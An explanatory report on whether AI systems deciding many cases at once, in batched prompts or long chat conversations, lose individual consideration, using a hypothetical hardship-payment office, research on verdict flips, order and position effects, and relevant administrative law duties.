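# Individual consideration when AI systems decide many cases at once

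## How AI systems decide many cases at once

Public bodies, insurers, employers and schools make decisions about large numbers of people, and some now give part of that work to AI systems. An AI system can go through a thousand benefits applications, or a university's requests for extra time in exams, in minutes, often taking several cases together. But in many of these decisions, the decision-maker is expected, and sometimes legally required, to consider each case on its own relevant facts and be really open to making an exception. The central question is whether deciding in batches erodes this individual consideration. To answer it, batch decisions must be compared with those the same system makes one case at a time, and with those of human officials, who can also fail to look closely at each case.

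### Models, prompts and context

Most of the systems at issue run on language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or piece of a word (a "token"). A language model acquires a good deal of general knowledge during training. *Parametric memory and context*, a teaching page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes this knowledge from the prompt, which is the text a user supplies when asking a question. In an office, the prompt would normally contain the instructions (the rules, the guidance and the form of answer wanted) and then the application itself.

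The context is all the text the model reads before answering. Anthropic's *Context windows* also counts the response itself, so a model halfway through a list of verdicts has its earlier verdicts in its context. In a conversation, the earlier messages and answers stay in the context as well. Much of the technical side of the subject concerns which applicants share a context.

Automated decisions do not always involve a language model. In *AI and Public Law*, Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, uses "automated decision-making" to cover both AI and simpler aids, such as a computerised decision tree that takes an official through a decision in stages. He also distinguishes systems by the position of the human. An official "in the loop" takes the decision with AI as an aid, while an official "over the loop" supervises the system without taking part in individual cases. Other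 systems run with no human in the loop. An organisation chart is not enough to establish which arrangement an office has, because an official who is formally in the loop may sign whatever appears on the screen.

### The hardship office

Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications for a hardship payment under a statute providing that it "may" pay a person in financial difficulty. The word "may" gives the office discretion, a legal power to choose between outcomes. If the statute provided that it "must" pay everyone with an income below a certain sum, the office would have a fixed rule to apply and much less to weigh.

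The office is invented, but powers like this exist. In April 2026 a new Crisis and Resilience Fund began in England, and the government's *Crisis and Resilience Fund guidance for local authorities in England* (2026) helps councils design their own schemes under it. Gloucester City Council's *Housing Payments Policy* (2026) describes its scheme as purely discretionary, with no statutory right to a payment. East Hampshire District Council's *Crisis and Resilience housing payment* page lists some entry conditions, such as receiving housing benefit, but no other set criteria. The council treats each application on its own merits and considers, among other things, savings, medical circumstances, efforts to reduce the rent and "any other special situations".

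Suppose the hardship office's general rule is to refuse anyone with more than £1,000 in savings. Application 412 comes from a woman with £1,400. In the last paragraph of her letter, she explains that the money will pay for her son's funeral next week. This is a decisive fact because it should change the outcome the rule would give. Whether it does depends partly on how the office processes its applications.

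The simplest method is to send the AI system one prompt per case. The office sends the instructions with application 412, receives a verdict, and then starts a new request for application 413. For 1,000 applications, this takes 1,000 requests, each of which repeats the instructions.

The office could instead put 25 cases in each prompt and ask for a verdict on each, which is called in-context batching. This takes only 40 requests. Application 412 is the twelfth case in the seventeenth batch, and the other 24 cases in that batch are its neighbours. Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Judged in Company* that a model writing the twelfth verdict has already read the other 24 cases and the eleven verdicts it has just written. The model's design does not enforce separability, the property that a case gets the same verdict whatever its neighbours, their order and its own position.

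An official using a chat assistant might instead paste one application after another into a single long conversation. By the time she reaches application 412, the context holds the 411 earlier applications and the answers to them, or as many as fit. Every model has a limit on context length, so the software may drop or summarise the oldest part of a long conversation.

A system can also look up past decisions that resemble application 412 and add them to the prompt, so that the office treats similar cases alike. Sales sees value in this kind of checking. In areas with very large numbers of decisions, such as immigration or welfare, an automated system can compare its reasoning with that of every past decision, which no human official could do.

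Finally, the office may use the model only to recommend decisions. The model lists 1,000 names, each with "grant" or "refuse" and a line of reasons, and an official approves the list. This can follow any of the other methods, so an office may well combine two or three of them. For example, it might give the model batches of 25 cases, with past decisions in the prompt, and have an official sign the resulting list.

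"Batch processing" can mean putting several cases in one request or submitting many separate requests together. AI companies sell batch services of the second kind, which accept thousands of requests at once and return the answers later, usually at a discount. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) explains that such a service changes how requests queue and what they cost, but each item still has its own request. Anthropic's *Message Batches* documentation likewise describes a service that handles each request independently. If an office reports only that it uses "batch processing", readers therefore can't tell whether its applicants share a context.

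### Why batching is attractive

Providers charge for each token of input and output. An office with 1,000 cases pays for the same instructions 1,000 times if it puts one case in each prompt, but only 40 times if it puts 25 cases in each.

In *Batch Prompting*, Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023) proposed putting several cases in one prompt. Their prompts opened with worked examples to show the model what to do. If a prompt has K examples and one new case, roughly 1/(K + 1) of the tokens go to the new case. With b new cases, the share is b/(K + b). With twelve examples, going from one new case to six raises the share from about 8% (1/13) to 33% (6/18). In their experiments, putting six cases in each prompt cut the tokens and time used by up to a factor of five.

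If the hardship office's instructions take 4,000 tokens and each application takes 1,000, processing 1,000 applications one at a time takes 1,000 × 5,000 = 5 million input tokens. Batches of 25 reduce this to 40 × 29,000 = 1.16 million, which is 77% less. The reduction is smaller when applications are longer. If each one comes with bank statements and medical letters and runs to 10,000 tokens, batching reduces the total by only 27%.

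These large percentages may represent small sums of money. Anthropic's *Content moderation* guide lists a price of $5 per million input tokens for its model Claude Opus 5. At that price, the input for 1,000 decisions would cost the office with short applications $25 if it processed them one at a time and $5.80 if it processed them in batches. Saving about $19 looks like a poor reason to risk even one wrong refusal. The case for batching is much stronger for a business with very high volumes, such as the guide's example of a social media platform with a billion posts a month. Anthropic suggests putting several messages in one prompt when moderation doesn't need to happen in real time, but cautions that larger batches might slightly lower quality.

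Putting many cases in one prompt seems to reduce quality only slightly on average. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested eight models on 3,962 tweets that trained research assistants had already labelled. For six of the eight, accuracy with up to 100 tweets per prompt stayed within 2 percentage points of accuracy with one, while token costs fell by more than 80%. That difference in accuracy was smaller than the disagreement among the human coders. Hilbig put ten items in each prompt across 34 political science tasks and also saw little change in average scores among usable answers, but some combinations of model and task failed badly, with 72% of responses unusable in the worst case.

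Neither result transfers easily to the hardship office, because applications are much longer than tweets and the decisions can affect whether people can pay their rent. Accuracy is also measured across the whole batch, so it can stay the same even if some applicants lose a payment they would have received had their applications been decided alone, while others gain one.

### Three ways to lose individual consideration

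The woman who wrote application 412 can fail to get individual consideration in three quite different ways.

Another case may affect her result. Suppose that several of the 24 applicants assessed with her have no money. Her £1,400 may seem comfortable by comparison, so the model refuses an application that it would have granted on its own. This is cross-case contamination, in which one person's case influences the decision in another's when the decisions should be independent.

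A rule may settle her case in advance. If the prompt tells the model to refuse everyone with savings above £1,000 and allows no exceptions, the model will refuse her even if it processes every word about the funeral. The other cases in the prompt don't cause this, so giving each case its own prompt would produce the same result. Where the office has discretion, restricting it in advance like this, which lawyers call fettering, may be unlawful.

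Alternatively, nobody may attend to her case. The list reads "refuse: savings above limit", and the official approves it at five seconds a line, which gets through all 1,000 lines in under an hour and a half. The model can also miss the last paragraph of a letter. The form of its answer may then hide the omission, and the two sample prompts in Anthropic's guide happen to show how. The prompt for a single message requires an explicit true or false. The prompt for a batch reminds the model to analyse every message but asks only for a list of those that break the rules. The output is the same whether a message missing from that list passed inspection or was skipped. An office that asked its model for "the applications to grant" would have this problem with every refusal.

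The distinction matters because each problem needs a different remedy. Giving each case its own prompt keeps other cases out of it, but doesn't make the savings limit more flexible or the official more attentive. An official who reads every file carefully will find out about the funeral, but this helps the applicant only if the official has authority to make an exception to the limit.

All three failures can occur without a computer. Officials compare each file with the one before, and they apply office policy without thinking about it. Sales cites a 1992 case for its example of a Home Secretary acting as a "rubber stamp" on the advice of others. An AI system may make such failures more or less common, and evidence about the system alone cannot show which.

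### Independent and comparative decisions

Influence between cases is a fault only when the decisions should be independent, meaning that the right answer for one applicant does not depend on the others. Whether a person qualifies for a benefit is one example. Other decisions are comparative, as when an employer filling one post has to weigh the candidates against each other. A system that kept those candidates strictly apart would do the job badly.

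Hardship payments can fall between the two, because the money may run out. East Hampshire District Council considers the amount left in the fund, among other things. Gloucester City Council makes no further awards in a financial year once it has spent its allocation. Other people's applications therefore affect someone who applies late in the year, but only through the balance of the fund, which the schemes openly provide for and which is the same for everybody applying that day. No scheme provides for an applicant's chances to depend on which 24 other applicants share her prompt. An office that has to ration would want to compare her with everyone competing for the money, not with a random 24 of them. For simplicity, the example assumes that the hardship office can afford every payment it ought to make, so that its decisions are independent.

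When Pipal and colleagues had models sort tweets into topics, however, several models became more accurate with larger batches, possibly because the other tweets helped to show where one category ended and the next began. The influence of other cases is therefore not always an error, and might on average bring a model closer to the right standard. But if the applicant in case 412 would have received the payment had her application been batched with different ones, something with no bearing on her claim has decided it. She can fairly object to that even in a year when the office made fewer mistakes overall.

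### A family of legal duties

Her legal grounds for objecting are less simple, because the "right to individual consideration" is a loose name for several duties. Sales treats them separately in English administrative law, the law on how public bodies use their powers. An official with a discretion must not fetter it, and must take relevant considerations into account and ignore irrelevant ones. The procedure must be fair, which in some circumstances means an oral hearing. Where legislation gives a decision to a particular person, that person must not simply hand it to someone else, and it is an open question how far they may hand it to a machine. There is no general duty to give reasons, though statute or fairness often requires them.

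An office can satisfy one of these duties and breach another. If it hears the applicant at length about the funeral and then applies the £1,000 limit regardless, it has given her a hearing but fettered its discretion. If it is willing to make exceptions but its system drops the last paragraph of every letter, the more likely complaint is that it ignored a relevant consideration.

The law differs in other countries. In the United States, the argument for individual consideration often rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that this guarantee requires a state to offer a hearing before it cuts off certain welfare benefits. The kind of decision also matters. An official has little discretion when a statute says what they "must" do. Private insurers and employers are subject mainly to contract, discrimination and data protection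 law, under which their duties to an individual applicant differ and may be much weaker.

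## Cases that share one prompt

To see how the 24 neighbours of application 412 could affect its result, it helps to follow the model through the prompt they share.

### How a neighbour can affect a verdict

The model processes the prompt from beginning to end, and its representation of each word depends on the words before it. By the time it reaches the woman's £1,400, it has processed eleven other people's finances, which can affect how it interprets hers. It then processes the thirteen applications after hers before writing anything.

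The list of verdicts comes next, and each verdict can depend on the ones already written. If x stands for the whole prompt and y₁ to y₂₅ for the verdicts, the probability of a complete list is a product of 25 factors:

P(y₁, …, y₂₅ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y₂₅ | x, y₁, …, y₂₄)

The woman's factor is the twelfth. It can depend on everyone's application, because x contains all of them, and on the eleven verdicts before hers. Xie and Alanwar call these routes the text channel and the verdict channel. If the neighbouring applicants are poorer and make £1,400 look comfortable, that effect comes through the text channel. Eleven refusals in a row might make a twelfth more or less likely through the verdict channel. A model could learn in training to disregard both, so the formula shows only that influence is possible, and measuring it takes an experiment.

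### Separability and flips

Xie and Alanwar call a system separable if each case gets the same verdict regardless of its position, its neighbours and their order. Formally, Yᵢ(c) = Yᵢ(c′) for every case i and any two sets of these surroundings c and c′, where Yᵢ(c) is the verdict on case i in surroundings c.

A single exception breaks separability, so an office will usually care more about how often its system falls short. A flip is a change of decision on an unchanged case when only its surroundings change. Suppose the office deals the same n applications into random batches twice. If a case wins approval in a share p of all random batches, the two runs disagree about it when the first approves and the second refuses, or the reverse. The chance of that is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, or 2p(1 − p). Averaging over all the cases gives

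expected flip rate = (2/n) × the sum of p(1 − p) over all n cases.

The rate is zero only if every p is 0 or 1, which is the same as saying that the decisions are separable.

Suppose 800 of the hardship office's 1,000 applications are clear, so the model decides them the same way in any batch. The other 200 are borderline, each with p = 0.7. Clear cases add nothing to the sum, and each borderline case adds 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The expected flip rate is (2/1,000) × 200 × 0.21 = 0.084. If the office reshuffles its applications and runs them again, about 84 people get a different answer.

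On average, 42 of the 84 lose a payment and 42 gain one. The office grants about 140 of the borderline applications in each run, so a manager comparing the totals would not notice the flips. Flips are most common when the odds are near even. With p = 0.5, the same 200 applications would produce 100 flips, and with p = 0.95 only 19.

### What changes when the batches change

These figures for the office are invented. Xie and Alanwar measured real ones on three tasks with 2,000 items each. The models rated how harmful social media comments were, graded students' short science answers against a reference answer, and predicted star ratings from the text of reviews. The researchers then turned each rating into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a comment reached the level of insulting or harassing a person.

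The main experiment used five open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size. Each model judged every item alone and then in batches of 25, with the items randomly assigned to batches three independent times. The models always chose the most likely next token, so the changes in their judgments did not come from randomness in choosing tokens.

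The model Qwen3-4B graded one student's answer that a human had marked correct. It also marked the answer correct when it was alone in the prompt. Across three random batches, it marked the same answer only partially correct in the first two and correct in the third. It gave each of these verdicts a probability of at least 85%, so its apparent confidence would not have warned a reader that the verdict could change.

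Almost any change to a prompt changes some verdicts, so the researchers measured how many decisions change for trivial reasons. For one baseline they renamed the item labels, from "c0" to "m0" and so on, and for another they reworded the instruction. They also ran the same prompts one at a time instead of several together on one chip, which changes only the numerical rounding. This alone changed 0.5–2.1% of decisions on the harm and grading tasks. The table compares new random batches with the largest baseline for each model and task.

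| Task and change | Five models, 4–9 billion parameters | Four models, 14–32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and grading: new random batches | 11–22% of decisions flip | 6–15% |
| Harm and grading: largest baseline | 4.2–8.4% | 1.8–5.5% |
| Star ratings: new random batches | 2.9–3.9% | not tested |
| Star ratings: largest baseline | 1.3–2.2% | not tested |

On harm and grading, the average was about one decision in seven for the smaller models and one in ten for the larger. New batches changed 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more decisions than the largest baseline in the smaller models, and 4.2 to 9.1 points more in the larger ones. Grading decisions changed even though the models were told in the prompt that each answer is graded on its own, so a similar line in the hardship office's instructions would not guarantee that each case is decided on its own. Smaller batches only partly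 solved the problem. With five items in a prompt, the smaller models' decisions differed from their single-item decisions on 9–16% of harm and grading items, compared with 12–23% with fifty.

Some of the disagreement between batched and single-item decisions is a consistent shift. Gemma-4 put 49% of the comments above the harm threshold when it judged them one at a time and 31% in batches. Across the five models, a random batch disagreed with the single-item decision on 10.9–19.8% of items, and even the majority verdict of fifteen random batches disagreed on 8.4–17.8%. So for many items, a model usually gives one answer in batches and a different one when it judges the item alone. The answer given alone is not always better. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the batch majority matched the human label more than half the time when the two answers differed.

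The finding mostly does not extend to star ratings. Models changed the number of stars for 16–21% of reviews, but usually to a neighbouring rating on the same side of the threshold, which was four stars or more. Few reviews left a model close to undecided about whether they met it. Parts of the hardship office's work with similarly few close cases, such as checking whether an applicant lives in the district, may be fairly safe to batch. Deciding whether a person's circumstances justify an exception looks more like judging harm. Setting aside the cases the model seems unsure about would not be enough to protect the rest, because on harm and grading, even the items that models were sure about when judging them alone flipped 6–21% of the time.

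### Order, position and neighbours

A new random batch changes everything about a case's surroundings at once, so Xie and Alanwar changed some parts and held others fixed to find out which part matters. In one condition, they kept the same 25 items together but put them in a new order. This flipped 13.6% of decisions on average across the five smaller models on harm and grading, compared with 14.8% for entirely new batches. Most of the flips would therefore happen even if every case kept the same neighbours.

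In the full breakdown, the order of the neighbours accounts for 62–80% of flips and the item's own position for 5–17%. The choice of neighbours alone accounts for up to 14%, and the rest comes from position and neighbours in combination. The choice of neighbours matters somewhat more for the models' underlying scores. In a follow-up that ran every batch in nine different orders, it accounted for 11–22% of the variation due to surroundings. Voting over reordered batches can't remove this effect, because the neighbours are the same in every order.

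If anything, it is worse for the applicant that the order of cases affects the decision. An official who refused the woman because others in her batch were poorer would at least be considering need, although the scheme gives no basis for that comparison, whereas the order in which 24 strangers appear in a file has nothing to do with need.

To test how neighbouring items influence a decision, the researchers also stopped a model just before it wrote the verdict on a chosen item, edited what was already in the context, and checked whether the decision changed. Replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions on harm and grading. Replacing only the neighbours' texts changed 9–26%. Both therefore affect decisions, and their effects overlap, since replacing both together changed 9–22%. When the researchers lowered every earlier verdict by one level,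 between 8% and 54% of decisions changed, depending on the model and task.

Results for the first item in a batch are consistent with this. No verdicts come before it, though the other items' texts are still in the prompt. When the researchers kept an item in first position and reordered the others, 4.0% of decisions changed, compared with about 10–12% at the other positions they examined. It is unreasonable for a hardship payment to depend on an application's position in the batch.

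### Why a small shift changes many decisions

A model can rank cases almost as well as before and still decide one in seven differently, because a decision cuts a continuous score at a threshold. Suppose that the model's tendency to grant a payment is a number, and that it grants everything above zero. An applicant at +2 who loses half a point because of her neighbours still receives the money, but an applicant at +0.1 who loses the same amount doesn't. The number of flips therefore depends on how many cases are close to the threshold, as well as on how far the rest of the prompt shifts their scores.

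Xie and Alanwar give a formula for the flip rate. They assume that each score is the case's own average plus a part that comes from its surroundings, and that both parts follow a bell curve. D is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from the surroundings. If half of all cases pass the threshold and D is small, the flip rate is approximately √(2D)/π. About 4.5% of decisions flip when the surroundings contribute 1% of the variance, and 14.4% flip when they contribute 10%.

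The square root appears because variance is a squared quantity. If the surroundings contribute 1% of the variance, they typically shift a score by about a tenth of the overall spread of scores, and the number of cases close enough to the threshold to flip grows with the size of the shift. Cutting the variance from the surroundings by three quarters would therefore only halve the flips. In the experiment, the surroundings contributed 6–24% of the variance on harm and grading but less than 1% on star ratings.

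The formula is an approximation because it assumes that surroundings affect every case equally. The researchers also used the model behind it to predict patterns they had not fitted it to. Most predictions were within one percentage point, but the model underestimated how many cases would have decisions that varied at all over many batches. This suggests that surroundings affect some cases more than others.

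### Screening decisions and long lists

In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, a separate group, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), had two models decide which of 6,642 research papers belonged in five literature reviews on software engineering. The task is similar in form to screening applications, since the model reads a short text, applies written criteria, and includes or excludes it. When given papers in batches of 20 instead of one per prompt, Llama 3.3 70B changed 5.6–26.7% of its decisions, depending on the review, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini changed 1.3–14.0%.

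Part of GPT-5-mini's apparent batch effect may be general sensitivity to the prompt, because adding one sentence about the expected share of relevant papers changed 0.9–9.3% of its batched decisions. The same sentence changed none of Llama's 6,642 batched decisions, so noise is a less likely explanation for the much larger changes that batching produced in Llama. However, the study tested only one arrangement of batches, so it does not show how many decisions would change if the cases were reshuffled.

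In one of the reviews, batching raised Llama's F2 score from 0.37 to 0.46, even though it changed 85 decisions from right to wrong and only 29 from wrong to right. F2 penalises missing a relevant paper more than including an irrelevant one, so it can improve while the total number of errors grows. The review's organisers might reasonably accept the extra errors because a person can discard irrelevant papers later, but if the items were people, the 85 who were newly misjudged would have good reason to object.

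Hida and colleagues also found that the direction of the change depended on the mix of papers. In the four reviews where fewer than a fifth of papers were relevant, batching raised Llama's inclusion rate by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the one review where about half were relevant, batching lowered it by 25 points. They suggest that the model may drift towards including a middling share of each batch, as if it had a quota, although one balanced review is weak evidence for this. If the hardship office's model did the same, a deserving applicant would do worse in a batch of deserving applicants, which would be a serious fault in a scheme with no quota.

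Models can also become less accurate when a prompt contains many items. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave sixteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 2 and 2,000 items in one prompt. The tasks were simple, such as counting the positive film reviews in a list, and the researchers used only items that every model had got right alone. Performance fell slightly at about 20 to 100 items and then collapsed on longer lists. With 2,000 items, every model gave the right total less than 20% of the time.

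One mistake can spoil a total, so these figures are not error rates for individual cases. A model that was right about each item 99% of the time would get all 100 items right only 37% of the time, if its errors were independent. When Chen and colleagues more than doubled the average length of the items by adding irrelevant text, success rates hardly changed. The number of items contributed more to the decline than the length of the prompt did. An office therefore can't assume that a batch is safe just because it fits comfortably within the model's context limit.

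In another version of the experiment, twelve of the models had to give an answer for each item before giving the total. The model left out some items in 171 of 4,620 runs. Almost all of those 171 runs had 500 or more items, and only 27 of the outputs suggested splitting the work into smaller batches. An applicant whose case is in a batch that large may get no verdict at all.

### Choosing between two candidates

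Comparing people side by side can also change which of their characteristics affect the decision. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked for the better candidate. Each pair appeared twice with the names swapped, so qualifications could not explain a preference for either sex. The models chose the candidate with the woman's name 56.9% of the time. When they scored the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, the average gap in favour of women was negligible and not statistically significant for any individual model.

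Neither a candidate's name nor their place in the prompt should matter, even in a comparative decision like this one, yet the models picked the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. An employer who had checked for bias only by scoring CVs separately would have found almost none, and then deployed a system with preferences based on both name and position.

It is less clear that the comparison created the preference for women. The CVs were synthetic and closely matched, and the models had to choose one. When candidates are nearly equal, a slight preference can decide many choices, just as a small shift in scores flips many borderline cases. A ten-point scale may be too coarse to register such a preference. On this reading, the preference already existed and the forced choice made it visible, which is roughly Rozado's reason for using pairs. Either way, the form of the question determined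 whether the preference affected any candidates.

Position can also override a real difference between candidates. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, tested three older and smaller models on CVs of four quality levels. The models tended to favour the first CV when both were strong and a later one when both were weaker. The researchers repeated comparisons many times with more randomness to detect which option a model preferred overall, and found pairs in which the order was enough to make it choose the other. The effects of position were mostly stronger than those of gender.

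None of this is direct evidence about an office that asks for a separate verdict on each case, but it is relevant to how the office words its request. If the office asks which of 25 applicants most deserve help, it turns 25 independent decisions into a competition, and the order of applicants in the file could decide the outcome.

### What average accuracy misses

The best evidence for batching comes from studies of accuracy. Pipal and colleagues collected more than 960,000 classifications and concluded that batches of 25 to 100 are safe for most current models, but two small OpenAI models lost 27–36 percentage points of accuracy in batches of 250 or more.

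In *Low-Latency Semantic Processing with Optimal Prompt-Level Batching*, Qu, Madden and Li (2026) reached a similar conclusion with more capable commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy stayed flat from one to 100 documents per prompt when the models classified film reviews and tweets. It was also stable when they extracted terms from commercial contracts of about 9,800 tokens each, in batches of up to ten. A hardship application with bank statements attached is closer in length to these contracts than to a tweet. The study used only 100 documents per task, so it could have missed a drop in accuracy of a few points.

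Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2024), in *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once*, found that seven older models averaged 75.5% accuracy on single classification problems and 72.3% in batches. Xie and Alanwar's results are similar. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen harmful comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. On harm and grading, batching changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010 in the five smaller models. In the four larger models, batching improved AUROC on harm.

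These findings are consistent with the flips, because accuracy measures how many errors a run makes, not whom they affect. If two runs have error rates e₁ and e₂, and both get the same share e₁₂ of cases wrong, their flip rate is e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂. When two equally accurate runs make the same mistakes, the flip rate is zero, but it can be very high if they make different ones. At the error rates in Xie and Alanwar's data, two equally accurate runs could have any flip rate from zero to at least 41%.

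Suppose that all 200 of the hardship office's borderline applicants should receive a payment, and that the model gets the 800 clear cases right. Each run wrongly refuses about 60 people, so both are 94% accurate and a test of accuracy would rate them equally. But only about 18 people (200 × 0.3 × 0.3) are refused in both runs. Another 42 are refused only in the first run, and a different 42 only in the second. The formula gives 0.06 + 0.06 − 2 × 0.018 = 0.084, which is the same 84 people as before.

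Pipal and colleagues could not have seen this, because they shuffled their tweets once and kept that order throughout, so each tweet had only one set of neighbours at a given batch size. Qu and colleagues go further and suggest that modern models are powerful enough to judge each document independently. Flat accuracy does not establish that, since accuracy would also stay flat if neighbours pushed some verdicts up and others down in equal measure.

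Whether this matters depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know what proportion of tweets support a policy can tolerate errors that cancel out, so batching is a sensible way to save resources. Pipal and colleagues' comparison with human coders, who disagreed on 6–21% of labels, is also somewhat relevant outside research. If an applicant's result already depends on which official handles her file, a batch that adds a similar amount of luck may leave her no worse off. That is a reason to measure how much officials disagree too, but it does not make the luck that batching adds harmless, especially when the same model could have decided her case alone.

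### What remains unknown about stronger models

Xie and Alanwar's main models are small, and an office buying a system in late 2026 would probably choose a much more capable one. None of the studies here measured flips between random batches in the largest commercial models. Chen and colleagues and Qu and colleagues tested stronger systems but scored totals and average accuracy.

Larger models did not consistently flip fewer decisions. Gemma-4-31B flipped 8.4% of harm decisions and 5.9% of grading decisions, compared with 13.0% and 10.7% for the smaller Gemma model. In the Qwen3 family, however, the 32-billion-parameter model flipped more harm decisions (14.6%) than the 14-billion-parameter one (11.0%). A larger model can also be steadier when labels are renamed but no steadier when items are batched. In an earlier sample, renaming labels changed 3.2% of single-item decisions for Qwen3-4B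 and 1.1% for Qwen3-8B, while batched and single-item decisions disagreed about 13% of the time for both models.

Xie and Alanwar have one result from a closed commercial model, Jev 1.13, which they used to moderate Chinese comments. Putting 16 comments in each request changed 9.2% and 10.7% of decisions on two datasets, compared with 1.7% and 1.5% between repeated runs of the same batches. Batching can therefore affect closed models too. But Jev 1.13 answers each item against a shared context and does not write a list, so the test doesn't measure the verdict channel, and the result can't be generalized to other companies' systems.

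Step-by-step reasoning might help, since a model that works through each application before answering may rely less on the rest of the prompt. Xie and Alanwar turned reasoning off in the Qwen3 models, and Qu and colleagues disabled it throughout. In Rozado's paired comparisons, reasoning models were not measurably better at avoiding the gender preference, although that is a different task.

The star ratings are the best reason for optimism. If neighbouring cases mainly change a model's decision when it finds a case hard, a more capable model should change its decisions less often, because it would find fewer cases hard. This would help most where the file is hard to interpret, as when a letter mentions a funeral only in its last paragraph. It would help less where two careful officials who had read the letter could reasonably disagree about whether to pay. A statute that says "may" allows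 such disagreements, however good the model is.

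## Cases decided one after another in a conversation

When an official pastes applications into a chat assistant one at a time, the software normally sends the model the whole conversation with every new message. The model therefore processes the earlier applications and their answers again before it decides the next one. The official may well think that she is deciding the applications separately, because each has its own message and gets its own answer.

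Unlike in a batch, later applications can't affect application 412, because the official hasn't pasted them in yet. But the conversation already contains every earlier application with its verdict, and there may be hundreds of these instead of 24.

The method isn't cheap either. With the hardship office's short applications and 100-token answers, the model reads about 457,000 tokens to decide application 412, compared with 5,000 if it decides that application in its own prompt. Providers may charge less for repeated text, but the main attraction of a long conversation is convenience.

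### Assimilation and contrast

Earlier cases can influence a verdict in two opposite ways. Assimilation moves the verdict towards earlier verdicts, so a run of refusals makes another refusal more likely. The contrast effect makes a case look worse after strong cases and better after weak ones.

The simplest measure compares what happens after a grant with what happens after a refusal:

δ = P(grant | previous case granted) − P(grant | previous case refused)

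A positive δ points to assimilation and a negative one to contrast. This interpretation holds only if the cases come in random order. If the office sorts its files by district, and some districts are poorer than others, grants will tend to follow grants even if no case influences another.

Both effects can occur together. A strong application usually wins a grant, so its text makes the next applicant look worse while its verdict makes another grant more likely. Xie and Alanwar separated these text and verdict channels in batches. If the two effects cancel out, δ is zero even though both are present.

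In case 412, contrast would make the woman's £1,400 look comfortable after a run of applicants with no money. If the model had instead just written "refuse: savings above limit" ten times, assimilation might lead it to write the same line again. Either effect could lose her the payment for reasons unrelated to her son's funeral.

### Conversations full of "yes" or "no"

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how conversation history affects the judgments of twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a piece of code was ready for production, whether a comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was healthy. They judged each of 63 test items in a fresh conversation and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly mixed. Temkit wrote these answers into the conversation and made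 them correct, so a mostly-"no" history about code contained mostly bad code. With ten repetitions of each combination, the experiment produced 84,088 responses.

The average shift was 5.4 percentage points, with shifts in opposite directions partly cancelling out. The model's most common answer flipped in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. Some flips would occur by chance, because the most common answer to a borderline item can differ between two sets of ten runs. Flips were much more common in code review (29%) than for comments (11%) or meals (6%), perhaps because "ready for production" is the vaguest of the three standards, although "in financial difficulty" is also vague.

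Borderline items shifted most. The average shift was 4.1 points on items where a model had given the same answer in all its fresh conversations, and 13.5 points on items where its fresh answers were most divided. Relative to the spread of the shifts, the effect was a little more than twice as large for the most divided items (0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.15).

Five earlier cases shifted the answers about as much as fifty did, and Temkit did not test fewer than five. In a smaller test on two models, placing five "no" answers at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end or throughout made no detectable difference. If these results hold generally, an office can't solve the problem by starting a new conversation every 20 cases, since most applicants would still come after the first five.

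Ten of the twelve models showed a statistically significant shift. The shift was smaller in OpenAI's and Anthropic's more capable models, falling from 12.0 points in GPT-4.1 Nano to 3.8 in GPT-5.2, and from 7.7 in Claude Haiku 4.5 to 4.1 in Claude Opus 4.6. Google's models showed the opposite trend, although Temkit had less data on them.

### Do refusals lead to more refusals?

Temkit concludes that models move towards the prevailing answer and that refusals have a stronger effect than approvals. The difference in size is well supported. On the same items, the average shift in answers, ignoring direction, was 16.9 points after mostly-"no" histories, about 1.5 times the 11.1 points after mostly-"yes" histories.

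The direction is much less clear. Temkit defines a positive score as a move towards the more common answer in the history. The score averaged +5.3 points after mostly-"yes" histories, which is assimilation, but −11.3 points after mostly-"no" histories. By that definition, the models moved away from "no", yet Temkit interprets the negative score as a strong pull towards "no".

The detailed results fit the definition better than the interpretation. In the five most extreme examples involving ambiguous comments, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected each comment all ten times in a fresh conversation and accepted it all ten times after a history of mostly "no" answers. In a separate check on code review, two models gave "yes" a higher probability after either kind of history than in a fresh conversation.

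If models become more lenient after a run of rejections, contrast could explain it. The rejected items were bad, so a mediocre one would look good beside them. The experiment is therefore fairly strong evidence that earlier cases affect later verdicts, but weak evidence that refusals lead to more refusals.

The proportion of refusals may not be the main cause. Evenly mixed histories shifted answers by about 10 points, almost as much as histories that were mostly "no". When Temkit replaced the earlier judgments with factual questions, such as the capital of France, the shift fell to about a quarter of its size in one model and about 40% in another. Earlier judgments in the context seem to matter even when they are balanced.

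Temkit also had three small models judge 21 items in a row, so that their own earlier answers formed the history. When the items ran from clearly good to clearly bad, the share of "no" answers rose steadily, as it should in that order. Mixing good and bad items removed the rise, and Temkit recommends mixing where separate conversations are impractical. But answers in the mixed order differed from those in fresh conversations by 11.6 points on average, compared with 1.5 points in the sorted order, where opposite errors may have cancelled out.

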